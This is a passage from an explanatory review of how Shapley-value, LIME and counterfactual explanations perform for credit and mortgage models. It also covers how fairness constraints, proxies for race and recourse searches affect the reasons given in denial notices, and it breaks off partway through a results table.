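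Nobody knew the true reasons for the denials, so the researchers used two indirect tests. The first test finds another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If the model would approve that second applicant, something other than those features must have contributed to the denial. The second test changes the four features in the applicant's favour, usually by one standard deviation each, and measures how far the predicted risk falls.

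| Model and method | Lookalikes approved | Change in predicted risk (percentage points) | Applicants moved below the 10% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, Shapley (largest positive values) | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex models, random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, Shapley (largest positive values) | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
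| Logistic regression, random features | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, the four tools that listed the largest positive Shapley values did much better than LIME, which was only slightly better than choosing features at random. Changing the features those four tools identified always reduced risk by more than changing the four most closely correlated features. For LIME, this was true only 56% of the time.

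The other two Shapley tools ranked features by absolute size, ignoring the sign. On the complex models, the averages imply that about 19% of their lookalikes were approved. Ranking by absolute size is a mistake for a denial notice. If an applicant's attributions are 0.9 for late payments, −0.8 for a long credit history and 0.3 for recent inquiries, the long history becomes the second reason for the denial, although it helped the applicant. Nair and colleagues' procedure avoids this by dropping negative values first.

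For logistic regression, the better method depended on the test. Shapley values did better on lookalikes, but changing the features LIME identified lowered the predicted risk more. This is a practical example of the conflict between faithfulness tests that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

Both tests also have flaws. A feature the model doesn't use can pass the lookalike test if it is closely related to one the model does use. Suppose a model uses the number of late payments over the past year, and a tool names late payments over the past two years. The model will probably deny most lookalikes too, although the named feature had no effect on the score. The second test would catch this error, because changing the two-year count would leave the score unchanged.

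The second test changes each feature separately, though, so it can create impossible applicants, as ungrouped Shapley values do. The main version also reversed every yes-or-no feature, even when that hurt the applicant, but a version without such changes gave similar results. The finding for complex models is the most reliable, because the tools that listed the largest positive Shapley values did well on both tests.

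Even the features these tools identified had small effects. Most applicants stayed above the cutoff after all four changes, partly because many started far above it. The complex models also spread weight across hundreds of overlapping features, so changing one record of late payments leaves several others in place. This supports Nair and colleagues' advice to group related features before ranking them, though Blattner and Spiess did not test grouped attributions directly.

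Companies that had built their own models also explained those models. Changing the four named features moved 11% to 38% of applicants below the cutoff, depending on the company. These figures cannot be used to rank the tools because the companies' models also differed.

### How often the tools agreed

The researchers also compared the tools' answers in pairs, counting how many of the four features matched. They then repeated the count with features grouped into 14 categories, such as credit utilization and age of account.

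| Tools compared | Logistic regression: same features | Logistic regression: same categories | Complex models: same features | Complex models: same categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (largest positive values) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| LIME | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| All pairs | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

On a complex model, even two of the best tools typically shared fewer than two of the four features. The report's summary seems too optimistic in stating that most of this disagreement disappears once related features count as the same. Grouping features into 14 categories removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. Grouping them by type of loan removed more than half, but there were only four types, so even tools with almost nothing in common appeared to agree. The features that two of the best tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared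 with 0.17 for random pairs, so many of the disagreements were between features that were only moderately related.

Disagreement does not prove that either tool is wrong. The tools may have compared the applicants with different reference groups, and that difference alone can change the main reason for a denial. The study did not examine this possibility and recommended it for further research.

The reasons also depended on the model. The same Shapley method gave four features for the boosted trees and four for the large neural network, but only about 1.2 of them matched on average, even though the two models were almost equally accurate. This is not necessarily a fault, since the models may have relied on different patterns and a lender has to explain the model it used.

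Retraining the same type of model can also change the ranking of features. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The AUC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. The most and least important features had stable ranks, but the ranks of those in between varied. The rankings were for all accounts together, so they do not show how often an individual's reasons would change, but they suggest that the third and fourth reasons in a denial letter may be less stable than the first.

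Other recent comparisons of Shapley values and LIME are smaller. On German consumer credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that different versions of the Shapley method agreed on the ten most important features, while LIME shared only six of them. LIME scored best for stability in that study, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found Shapley values more stable in a fairness test on synthetic data. Stability is a poor substitute for accuracy, because a tool can consistently identify the same wrong feature.

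### Finding the features behind a racial gap

The companies also had to name the ten features that contributed most to the racial gap in each model's predictions. To check the answers, Blattner and Spiess resampled the white applicants until a named feature had about the same distribution in both groups. If bankruptcies were more common among minority applicants, for example, they would add white applicants with bankruptcies. They then measured how much the AIR rose.

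The best tools accounted for both how strongly a feature was associated with race and how much it affected the model's predictions. Equalising one feature identified by these tools raised the AIR by 0.17 on average. For tools that did not account for the feature's effect on predictions, the increase was only 0.06, and they usually did worse than choosing a feature at random. Two of these tools used versions of "leave-one-out" analysis, which measures how the gap changes when one feature is neutralised. These versions resemble lenders' usual drop-one analysis, but did not retrain the model.

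The test raised the AIR by 0.17 by making the white comparison group riskier, and it approved no additional minority applicants. It also changed other features correlated with the named one, since people with bankruptcies tend to have other credit problems.

### Dropping features and automated searches

The researchers then asked for less discriminatory versions of the models. Two companies recommended dropping the features that contributed most to the gap. For the boosted trees, one recommendation narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap.

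A tool can therefore identify the source of a gap correctly and still give bad advice about removing it. Suppose card utilization contributes heavily to the gap. If a lender drops utilization and retrains the model, the trees can approximate it from the balance and the credit limit, so the gap remains and the model has lost a convenient predictor.

Dropping features worked somewhat better with logistic regression, but in that case the researchers let an automatic procedure choose replacements, so the improvement may have come from the new features. A third company recommended giving some past borrowers more weight in training, which changed almost nothing.

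Three automated methods did much better. The researchers' method added a penalty for the racial gap to the training objective. One company combined such a penalty with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to predict each applicant's race from the credit model's output, and the credit model is trained to make that prediction harder. Another company searched combinations of features and settings without using race, and left the lender to compare the disparities of the finished models. Some lenders' lawyers may prefer this approach, as one institution in Black and colleagues' interviews did.

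The automated methods typically raised the AIR by about 0.10 and lowered the AUC by about 0.025. These are the approximate approval rates of the fairest boosted-tree model from each method, with everyone below a predicted risk of 20% approved:

| Model | Minority applicants approved | White applicants approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| First alternative | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
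| Second alternative | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Third alternative | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

The second alternative is the most convincing, because it approved more minority applicants without approving more white ones. The third approved many more people from both groups, so a lender that did not want to make more loans would have to tighten the cutoff, which could remove some of the gain.

The fairer models also approved more people who went on to default, but it is unclear how many more. The report's figures for wrong decisions cannot all be right, since one model supposedly lowered a false rejection rate of about 10% by 24 percentage points.

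A loss of 0.025 in AUC is a reduction of about 3%, more than the 1–2% that some lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues would accept. But a lender could choose a weaker penalty and lose less accuracy.

These results are strong evidence against simply dropping the features at the top of a list. They are weaker evidence against removing features in general, since the search that did not use race also tried different combinations of features. The companies also could not see the names of some features, which made it harder for analysts to use their judgement.

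### Whether the gains held on new data

To test the models on a different population, Blattner and Spiess built a second dataset with more applicants from areas with many Black and Hispanic households. The minority share rose from 20% to 28%, and the gap in default rates between the groups rose from 9 to 15 percentage points.

Both the original models and the alternatives became less accurate and less fair on the new data, but the alternatives from the automated methods kept their advantage. Searching again on the new data brought little further improvement. This is encouraging for lenders that expand into new areas, although they would still need to check the size of the gap there.

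In one version of the new search, the researchers withheld race and ethnicity, and the tools used predictions of race instead. Achieving the same fairness then lowered AUC by a further 0.01 to 0.02. A lender still needs some data on race to make the predictions.

### What carries over to mortgages

The study covered only credit cards and used only features from credit bureau records. A mortgage model would also use income, the loan-to-value ratio and the debt-to-income ratio. Each of these probably matters more than a typical field in a credit report, so changing four named features might affect a mortgage score more than it affected the scores in the study.

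The study also did not cover the notices that lenders send to applicants. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names, so the companies could not turn their answers into the reasons that applicants see. Tools that name different records of late payments might lead to the same sentence in a notice, while tools that name the same feature might lead to different sentences if the lenders using them chose different wording. No consumers took part, so the study cannot show whether applicants would have understood the reasons.

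The companies submitted their answers several years ago and may have improved their products since. The later comparisons of Shapley values and LIME used open-source methods, so they reveal little about what vendors sell now. However, both explanation tests need only a model and past applications, so a mortgage lender can run them on any product before buying it.

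## What a fairness constraint does to the reasons given

A fairness constraint changes how much weight a model gives each feature. A lender has to take the reasons in its denial letters from the model it uses, so some applicants will get different reasons even if the decision stays the same.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and none of them has more than one problem:

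| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio over 50% | 5 | 15 |
| Debt-to-income ratio of 43–50% | 5 | 15 |
| Short credit history | 15 | 5 |
| No problem | 75 | 65 |

The original model denies everyone with a ratio over 43%. It approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B, for an AIR of 0.78, and every declined applicant gets the same reason. The lender then fits a fairer model, which denies people with a ratio over 50% or a short credit history. It also denies 40 people but approves 80% of each group. Three quarters of the declined applicants in group A now learn their credit history was too short, and three quarters of those in group B learn their debts were too high.

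The fairer model still applies the same standards to everyone, and the reasons differ only because the two groups have different finances. Suppose another model denied members of group A only for a short history, and members of group B only for a ratio over 50%. It would approve 85% of each group but hold them to different standards. Someone with a long history and a ratio of 55% would get a loan in group A but not in group B. Both models have an AIR of 1, and counting reasons by group would show a difference for both. To tell them apart, an analyst has to compare people from different groups who have similar finances.

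### Comparing the reasons for matched applicants

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) proposes a measure based on this comparison. It matches each person with the most similar person in the other group who had the same recorded outcome. The match depends only on features that the analyst accepts as signs of creditworthiness, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, and ignores likely stand-ins for race, such as zip code. The matches are real people because changing only someone's race in the data can produce a combination of race and zip code that hardly exists.

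They explain both scores with integrated gradients, an alternative to Nair and colleagues' method. Both explanations use the same reference, the average for people in the first person's group with the same outcome. Suppose the first person earns $60,000 and the match earns $62,000, while their groups average $50,000 and $55,000. The first person is $10,000 above their own group's average and the match is $7,000 above theirs, so with separate references income would seem to help the first person more, even if the model treated income identically for both. When both are compared with the first group's average, they are $10,000 and $12,000 above it, which preserves the actual $2,000 difference between their incomes.

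Each explanation is a list of attributions, which Popoola and Sheppard treat as an arrow and scale to a length of 1. The inconsistency between two explanations is half the distance between the tips of the arrows:

inconsistency = ½ × ‖u − v‖ = sin(θ / 2)

Here u and v are the scaled lists and θ is the angle between them. The inconsistency is 0 if the features contribute in the same proportions and 1 if the explanations are exactly opposite. If income and debts contribute 0.8 and 0.6 to one score and 0.6 and 0.8 to the other, the inconsistency is 0.14.

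Popoola and Sheppard applied the measure to an ordinary neural network and to five methods that aim to equalise error rates between groups. They also trained a network with their own remedy, which adds the squared inconsistency to the training objective:

minimise prediction error + λ₁ × error rate gap + λ₂ × average squared inconsistency

The table compares the ordinary network, adversarial debiasing and the remedy. The last column gives the share of people who got the same decision as their match but for different reasons, a pattern Popoola and Sheppard call hidden bias.

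| Data | Model | AUC | Error rate gap | Inconsistency | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, by gender | Ordinary | 0.735 | 0.210 | 0.559 | 68% |
| | Adversarial | 0.731 | 0.135 | 0.556 | 71% |
| | Remedy | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 17% |
| US census incomes, by gender | Ordinary | 0.907 | 0.124 | 0.478 | 68% |
| | Adversarial | 0.895 | 0.158 | 0.485 | 67% |
| | Remedy | 0.876 | 0.062 | 0.083 | 1% |
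| 2024 HMDA mortgages, by race | Ordinary | 0.998 | 0.006 | 0.360 | 51% |
| | Adversarial | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.359 | 53% |
| | Remedy | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.159 | 1% |
| Simulated data | Ordinary | 0.992 | 0.049 | 0.293 | 39% |
| | Adversarial | 0.992 | 0.026 | 0.292 | 39% |
| | Remedy | 0.996 | 0.019 | 0.275 | 30% |

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that a model can pass tests of its outcomes while using different grounds to score different groups. On the mortgage data, even the ordinary network had almost equal error rates, yet half the people fell into the hidden bias category. The remedy greatly reduced the inconsistency on the three real datasets, but it lowered AUC by 0.042 on German credit, 0.031 on census incomes and 0.003 on mortgages.

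Three of the other fairness methods seemed to make the inconsistency worse, but that result is doubtful. One of them only moves the cutoffs after training, which should leave the explanation of the score unchanged, yet its inconsistency on the census data was 0.602, compared with 0.478 for the ordinary network.

### How much of the inconsistency is unequal treatment

The measured inconsistency can be large even when a model applies one simple formula to everyone. Suppose a model adds up income and savings with equal weights. One applicant is slightly above the reference on income and level with it on savings. The applicant's match is level with the reference on income and above it by the same amount on savings. Their scores are the same, but their arrows are at right angles, so the inconsistency is 0.71. This happens because every arrow is scaled to the same length, which makes a trivial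 difference between two people count as much as a large one.

This seems to matter in practice, judging by the simulated data. Popoola and Sheppard generated the outcomes from financial features alone, which had the same distribution in both groups. With an AUC of 0.992, the ordinary network must have come close to the true rule, which ignores group membership. Yet the measure still put 39% of people in the hidden bias category. Much of that is probably due to imperfect matches.

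Explanations may also be less reliable for one group than for another. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, warns that minority applicants are especially likely to receive unstable explanations when the data contain few people like them. In a comparison of matched pairs, this noise could look like different reasoning.

A separate problem with the mortgage result is that its AUC of 0.998 is far above the 0.68 to 0.80 that other researchers achieved when they predicted lenders' decisions from HMDA data. The most likely explanation is that the inputs included something lenders record only after deciding, such as the interest rate, in which case we can learn little from the model about how a lender would score a new application. The paper also gives two figures for the remedy's inconsistency on these data, 0.159 in its table and 0.26 in its text.

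The loss of accuracy on German credit is hard to judge too. In a separate test, Popoola and Sheppard used the inconsistency penalty without the penalty for unequal error rates, and the error rate gap fell to exactly zero, almost certainly because the model had stopped rejecting anyone. In that dataset, 70% of the people are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have a gap of zero and an F1 score, another measure of accuracy, of 0.8235, which is exactly the score they report. This undercuts their interpretation of the zero gap as a sign that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fair outcomes. In the same test, the penalty for unequal error rates widened the gap from 0.26 to 0.35 when used alone, so the test cannot show what happens to the reasons when a lender closes the gap.

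Popoola and Sheppard argue that giving the same decision for different reasons is disparate treatment under ECOA. That would be right if a lender held two groups to different standards, but it is much less convincing if the lender scores everyone with one formula that leaves out race, since two people with different files will have different strengths and weaknesses. The measure seems more useful for finding pairs of applicants whose files a compliance officer should compare.

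### How constraints reorder the features

Other studies compare the same model before and after a fairness constraint. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, did this for two medical datasets and for COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants. They ranked the features by average Shapley value, ignoring the sign, and then constrained the difference in error rates between Black people and everyone else. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order stayed the same and 0 if the rankings are unrelated:

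| Model | Infections in children (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Bleeding in heart patients (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

With seven features, a correlation of 0.82 could mean that one feature moved two places and two other pairs of neighbours swapped. That can be enough to change which features come first. The simplest model changed least on all three datasets. The bleeding models changed little, but most of them already had small disparities, so the constraint had less to correct.

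The change also differed between racial groups. For the random forest that predicted reoffending, the correlation was 0.72 among Black defendants and 0.87 among other defendants. A lender that checked only the overall ranking could miss a larger change in the reasons given to one group.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the fairness constraint itself. The constrained network for infections detected only about 1% of actual infections, down from 52%, so its new ranking describes a model that barely worked. Anderson and Visweswaran also did not measure how much retraining the same model would change the rankings, and Lin and Wang found that retraining alone can reorder the middle-ranked features.

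There is less evidence from credit data, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Fair Forests* (2017), the most important feature for German credit applicants changed from the status of their checking account to their housing when the researchers made the model fairer. On census data, *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) reports that feature importances moved further from the original model's as the fairness constraint tightened. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that requiring equal approval rates generally spread contributions over more features. If that happens in a lender's model, a denial letter with four reasons will account for less of the decision, and near-ties between reasons will become more common.

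Pangia and colleagues give mortgage size as an example of a feature whose bins the additive model LDA-XGB1 would merge to limit the feature's influence. In their simulated credit data, the fairness constraint did make the bins coarser, but mortgage size became substantially more important, as measured by how much its points vary between applicants. A plausible explanation is that the constraint removed more information from related features, such as the remaining balance, so the regression relied more on mortgage size. Monotonic constraints had already increased its importance before the researchers limited the information about race, so the fairness constraint was only part of the cause.

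With coarser bins, quite different mortgages earn the same points, and crossing a boundary can matter more to a declined applicant. The result would also be awkward to explain in a letter, because this model counts a larger existing mortgage in the applicant's favour. The lender might have to give the size of the mortgage as a reason to someone whose mortgage was too small.

The choice of correction method can matter as much as the decision to correct. In *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, Souverain and Égré (2024) used two methods to narrow the gap between men and women in a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The original model predicted this for fewer than 5% of women. One method raised the figure to 20% and the other to 100%. Souverain and Égré did not measure feature importance, but if these had been credit decisions, the second model would have approved every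 woman, leaving no denials of women to explain.

### Dividing a group gap among features

Attribution can also explain a gap between groups instead of one applicant's score. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues at the lender Discover Financial Services developed a method for this in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020). They use the Wasserstein distance, which compares the groups' scores rank by rank, as findr does. They also apply it to each feature's attributions and separate differences that favour the protected group from those that favour the comparison group.

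Suppose a scorecard gives three applicants in each group these points:

| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 40, 50, 60 | 30, 40, 50 |
| Credit history | 40, 30, 20 | 50, 40, 30 |
| Total | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80 |

The total scores show no gap because the debt-to-income ratio favours the comparison group by 10 points and credit history favours the protected group by 10. A lender that saw only the totals might later reduce the weight on credit history and be surprised when a gap appeared.

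The separate distances need not add up to the overall gap. Here both are 10, but the gap is zero. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which calculates the gap for different sets of features and uses Shapley values to divide the overall gap among the features, so that their contributions add up to it.

They suggest that a lender estimate applicants' race, measure the gap, list the features that contribute most to it, and then adjust the model using only that list. They consider it unacceptable under ECOA to use protected characteristics in training, a stricter view than Black and colleagues take. However, Blattner and Spiess found that tools that identified the right features could still be poor guides to removing them, so the lender would have to test the adjusted model.

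*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) divides a simpler quantity, the difference between two groups' average predictions, among the model's features. On the census data, marital status contributed more than any other feature to the accuracy of predicted incomes and was also a major source of the gap between women and men. A lender could use such a comparison to decide which features to examine more closely. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler tests, which measure how the gap changes after shuffling a feature's values or training the model without it.

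The division can also show how a model became fairer. When Begley and colleagues corrected the income model, the gap nearly closed because the effects of sex and relationship status offset those of marital status and other features. A credit model corrected this way would use an applicant's sex in the decision, which is disparate treatment, even though its approval rates would look fair.

### Penalizing attributions during training

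Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, put attributions to a protected characteristic into the training objective. They worked at the credit bureau Experian, and imagined an outside auditor who tries to explain a lender's scores by group membership. During training, a simple linear model plays the auditor and predicts the scores from the protected characteristic alone. The main model pays a penalty based on the squares of these Shapley values:

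φ = β × (z − average of z)

Here z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and β is the slope of the auditor's line. Because z takes only two values, β equals the difference between the groups' average scores, so the method penalizes that difference. It does not control which features the model uses, so the groups can still be judged on different grounds.

Hickey and colleagues tested the fairness penalty on the current accounts of about 72,000 customers, comparing people over 50 with younger people. A fairly strong penalty reduced the gap in favourable outcomes to 3.5 percentage points and lowered the AUC by 0.06. A still stronger penalty eliminated the gap because every customer's score passed the cutoff. A second method, which gives some past customers more weight in training, roughly halved the gap at a light setting without lowering the AUC. These results concern age, and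 either method could lower the AUC by a quite different amount if applied to race in mortgage lending.

### Why a zero attribution to race proves little

Lenders leave race out of their scoring models, so race has a Shapley value of zero in the versions suited to denial notices, even when other features act as proxies for it.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how a proxy takes over in a simple model of interest rates. Suppose loan officers set rates by salary, but also add one percentage point for non-white borrowers and subtract one for white borrowers. The racial gap is two points. A lender then trains a model on these past rates, using salary and zip code but not race. If salary is unrelated to the other two features, the groups are of equal size, and r is the correlation between race and a standardised zip code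 measure, the model learns:

rate = base rate − salary effect − r × zip code

The average racial gap in the model's rates is 2r², where r is the correlation, so the gap is 0.72 points when r is 0.6 and 1.62 points when r is 0.9. The attribution to race is zero in both cases. The model also overcharges white borrowers who live in mostly non-white areas, which the loan officers did not do.

Begley and colleagues found the same effect in the census data. They compared two models whose predictions matched for more than 98% of people. The first used sex, and its predictions had a gap of 0.193 between men and women. The second did not depend on sex, so sex had an attribution of zero, but the gap was still 0.184 because the model relied on marital status and relationship status instead. Begley and colleagues also warn that explanations can be made to look innocuous.

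When an analyst divides the gap among the features, their contributions must add up to the whole gap, even if the contribution of sex or race is zero. The total is therefore a better check than any single attribution. The total does not show that the gap is unlawful, because a feature such as the debt-to-income ratio may contribute to the gap and have a sound business justification.

Grabowicz and colleagues propose a way to keep a model from using features such as zip code as proxies for race. The lender includes race when training the model. To score an applicant, the lender calculates a prediction for each race and averages the predictions, weighted by each race's share of the population. In the example, salary keeps its original effect, zip code has none, and the gap between the groups disappears. The lender does not need the applicant's race to calculate the score, but it does need past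 borrowers' race to train the model, which carries the legal risk discussed earlier. If salaries differed between the groups, a gap would remain, because the method is designed to preserve the effect of every feature other than race.

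## Whether the stated reasons help an applicant get approved

Reasons that describe a model accurately may still not tell an applicant how to get a loan. Researchers use the term recourse for a change that an applicant can actually make and that would turn the denial into an approval. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested how often the features named in a denial letter offer it. They score each feature by the share of feasible changes to it that would reverse the decision:

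responsiveness = feasible new values that lead to approval ÷ all feasible new values

In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is denied credit. The model would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can change it. The calculation also accounts for how changing one attribute affects others, so a longer account history makes the applicant older too.

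### How often the named features could reverse a denial

Cheon and Ustun's team used three public credit datasets. The closest to mortgages covers home equity lines of credit, which are secured on the borrower's house. For each denied applicant, they listed the top four features according to Shapley values and according to LIME. The table gives percentages of denied applicants:

| Data and model | One feature could reverse the denial | Only several together could | Nothing could | Shapley list included a feature that could | LIME list included one |
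|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41% | 37% | 22% | 23% | 7% |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 25% | 22% | 53% | 18% | 7% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74% | 18% | 7% | 0% | 8% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68% | 20% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72% | 12% | 16% | 53% | 35% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76% | 13% | 12% | 57% | 58% |

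With logistic regression on the home equity data, 77% of the Shapley lists contained no feature that could reverse the denial by itself. Most of these failures come from the model, because 59% of the denied applicants had no such feature to list. For the other 41%, just over half of the Shapley lists included one. Restricting the lists to features that people can change raised the share that included such a feature only a little, from 23% to 30%.

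The German results look worse than they should. Cheon and colleagues treated 27 of the 36 features as fixed, including the amount and length of the loan. But an applicant can ask to borrow less, and for a mortgage applicant that is often the most obvious change to make. Other rules were generous, since they let anyone's income rise to the highest band.

Even a feature that could reverse the denial may mislead an applicant who does not know which way to change it, or how far. In another test with boosted trees, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have got them approved was a drop of at least $581. Fewer than 7% of the lists had even one feature that could reverse the denial by itself, kept doing so at every value beyond some threshold,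 and had to move in the direction most people would expect. A monotonic constraint on utilization and income would rule out both oddities, which is a good reason for a lender to accept the small loss of accuracy it usually causes.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders list the most responsive features instead, and give applicants no explanation when nothing could reverse the denial. US lenders could not do this in their adverse action notices, which must give the principal reasons for a denial even if nobody can change them.

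### An attribution and a counterfactual for the same denial

Suppose Lee applies to the lender that scored Dana with a points scorecard, and gets 190 points when 200 are needed. Lee's oldest account is two years old. Lee earns $6,000 a month and spends $2,280 of it, or 38%, on debt payments.

| Feature | Lee's points | Average of applicants at or just above 200 | Lee's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
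| Income | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Late payments | 56 | 46 | −10 |
| Total | 190 | 202 | 12 |

The attribution clearly identifies a short credit history as the main reason for Lee's denial. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have produced a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal counterfactual as one that changes the applicant's values as little as possible, but recommends giving several in many situations.

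Suppose a debt-to-income ratio between 30% and 36% earns 52 points, and a five-year-old account earns 30. Lee would have passed with debt payments about $125 a month lower, or with a credit history three years longer. If the letter gave only the main reason, Lee would probably conclude that the only option was to wait. Paying off a small loan would work much sooner, but the letter would leave out the debt-to-income ratio because it accounts for only 2 points of Lee's shortfall.

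Both explanations are true, but they serve different purposes. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes principal reasons as closer to a justification of the decision, and counterfactuals as guidance for getting a different one. For example, a notice may give "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as a principal reason, while a counterfactual would specify how much more income the applicant needed.

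### Finding the easiest change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, developed a way to search for such changes in models that add up weighted features. A scorecard is one of these, once each band counts as a separate feature. The search solves:

minimise the cost of the changes, subject to the new score reaching the cutoff and every change being feasible

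The difficulty of a change can be measured by how far the applicant has to move relative to other people, for example from the 50th to the 60th percentile of income. The solver either finds the easiest set of changes that would get the applicant approved or proves that none exists, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Ustun and colleagues propose adding a list of these options, which they call a flipset, to the adverse action notice. One hypothetical applicant could get approved by going from five credit cards to three, or by reducing debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

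Even if anyone can read a model, an applicant may have no way to reverse a denial. Lowering Dana's debt-to-income ratio from 45% to below 30% would mean cutting monthly debt payments by more than $900, and it would add 40 points. Dana's score would then be 198, two points short of approval, so fixing the main reason for the denial would not reverse it.

Ustun and colleagues show that a linear model guarantees everyone recourse if applicants can change all of its features and it does not give everyone the same decision. Most credit models fail the first condition because they use past payment records, which applicants can't change. Raising the cutoff for approval can also remove recourse, or leave only absurd options such as increasing an income from $50,000 to $1 million. A lender can check for these problems before it adopts a model by searching for changes that would get past applicants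 approved.

### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind this kind of advice. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action in the real world. If someone takes a better-paid job to raise their income, their length of employment goes back to zero, and a model that counts both may deny them again.

The connection between features can also work in the applicant's favour. Suppose Dana adds $36,000 to the down payment, which lowers the loan-to-value ratio to 80%, and that this ratio earns 60 points instead of 30. At 7% interest over 30 years, the smaller loan also cuts the monthly payment by about $240, so the debt-to-income ratio falls to 41% and earns another 15 points. Dana now has 203 points and passes. A search that treated the two ratios as independent would not account for one action changing both.

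The second assumption is that the applicants' data can be used to put different features on a common scale. Records of past loans don't show whether a particular person would find it harder to earn $5,000 more or to wait six months. The third is that lenders can ignore the rest of the applicant's life. Dana might have to empty a retirement account to find the $36,000.

The fourth assumption is that the model stays the same, responds in a consistent direction and makes only yes-or-no decisions. If Lee waits three years, the lender may have replaced its scorecard. A mortgage lender also sets an interest rate, so an applicant who follows the advice may get approved at a rate they cannot afford.

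Lenders also gain some power by choosing which options to mention. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose advice that serves its own interests, and that giving applicants many options to avoid this could eventually reveal the model. These concerns support presenting a counterfactual as an illustration and giving more than one, but they seem weak reasons to withhold counterfactuals, since Lee would still be better off knowing about the $125.

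### Reasons that help without offering recourse

Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that the notice is also meant to expose errors and discrimination. A feature can expose either one even if the applicant cannot change it.

Suppose Dana's late payment was a bank's mistake. Cheon and colleagues treat a history of late payments as fixed, so it would get a responsiveness score of 0, and a letter based on these scores would leave out the item Dana should dispute. Applicants also cannot quickly change how long they have lived at their address, but if they learn that the lender counted it, they may want to ask whether the rule disadvantages a protected group. Barocas and colleagues note that an applicant who receives only useful advice might never learn what counted most against them.

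The experiments therefore show that attributions are a poor guide to getting approved, but not that lenders should stop reporting them. The most sensible approach is for lenders to state the principal reasons and add a separate flipset, clearly labelled as advice.

### Equalising the effort between groups

If getting approved takes more effort for one group than for another, a lender could also treat that difference as a disparity to reduce. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, define an applicant's effort as the lowest weighted cost of the changes needed to reach the cutoff. For logistic regression, if no limit on the changes gets in the way, this is:

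effort = shortfall in log-odds ÷ S, where S = √(Σⱼ wⱼ² / cⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and cⱼ is the difficulty of changing it. Suppose two features have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, and each has a difficulty of 1. Then S is 1, and an applicant with a shortfall of 0.5 needs an effort of 0.5. If the second feature cannot change, S falls to 0.6 and the effort rises to 0.83.

The lender then adds the difference between groups to the training objective:

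minimise prediction error + λ × |average effort of rejected women − average effort of rejected men|

Fang and colleagues also tested a causal version, which counts only the applicant's direct actions and not their effects. It would count a smaller loan, for example, but not the resulting lower loan-to-value ratio.

They matched HMDA records to repayment records from Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, and obtained 9,195 loans from 2018 with the borrower's sex. The model included credit scores, which the public HMDA files lack. All of these borrowers had received a loan, so the "rejected applicants" are people to whom the model would have denied one. The results are averages over five runs:

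| Penalty | Reduction in effort gap | AUC | Expected loss per approved loan | Risk-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.724 | $7,251 | 11.5% |
| Independent changes, weakest | 10% | 0.724 | $7,186 | 11.5% |
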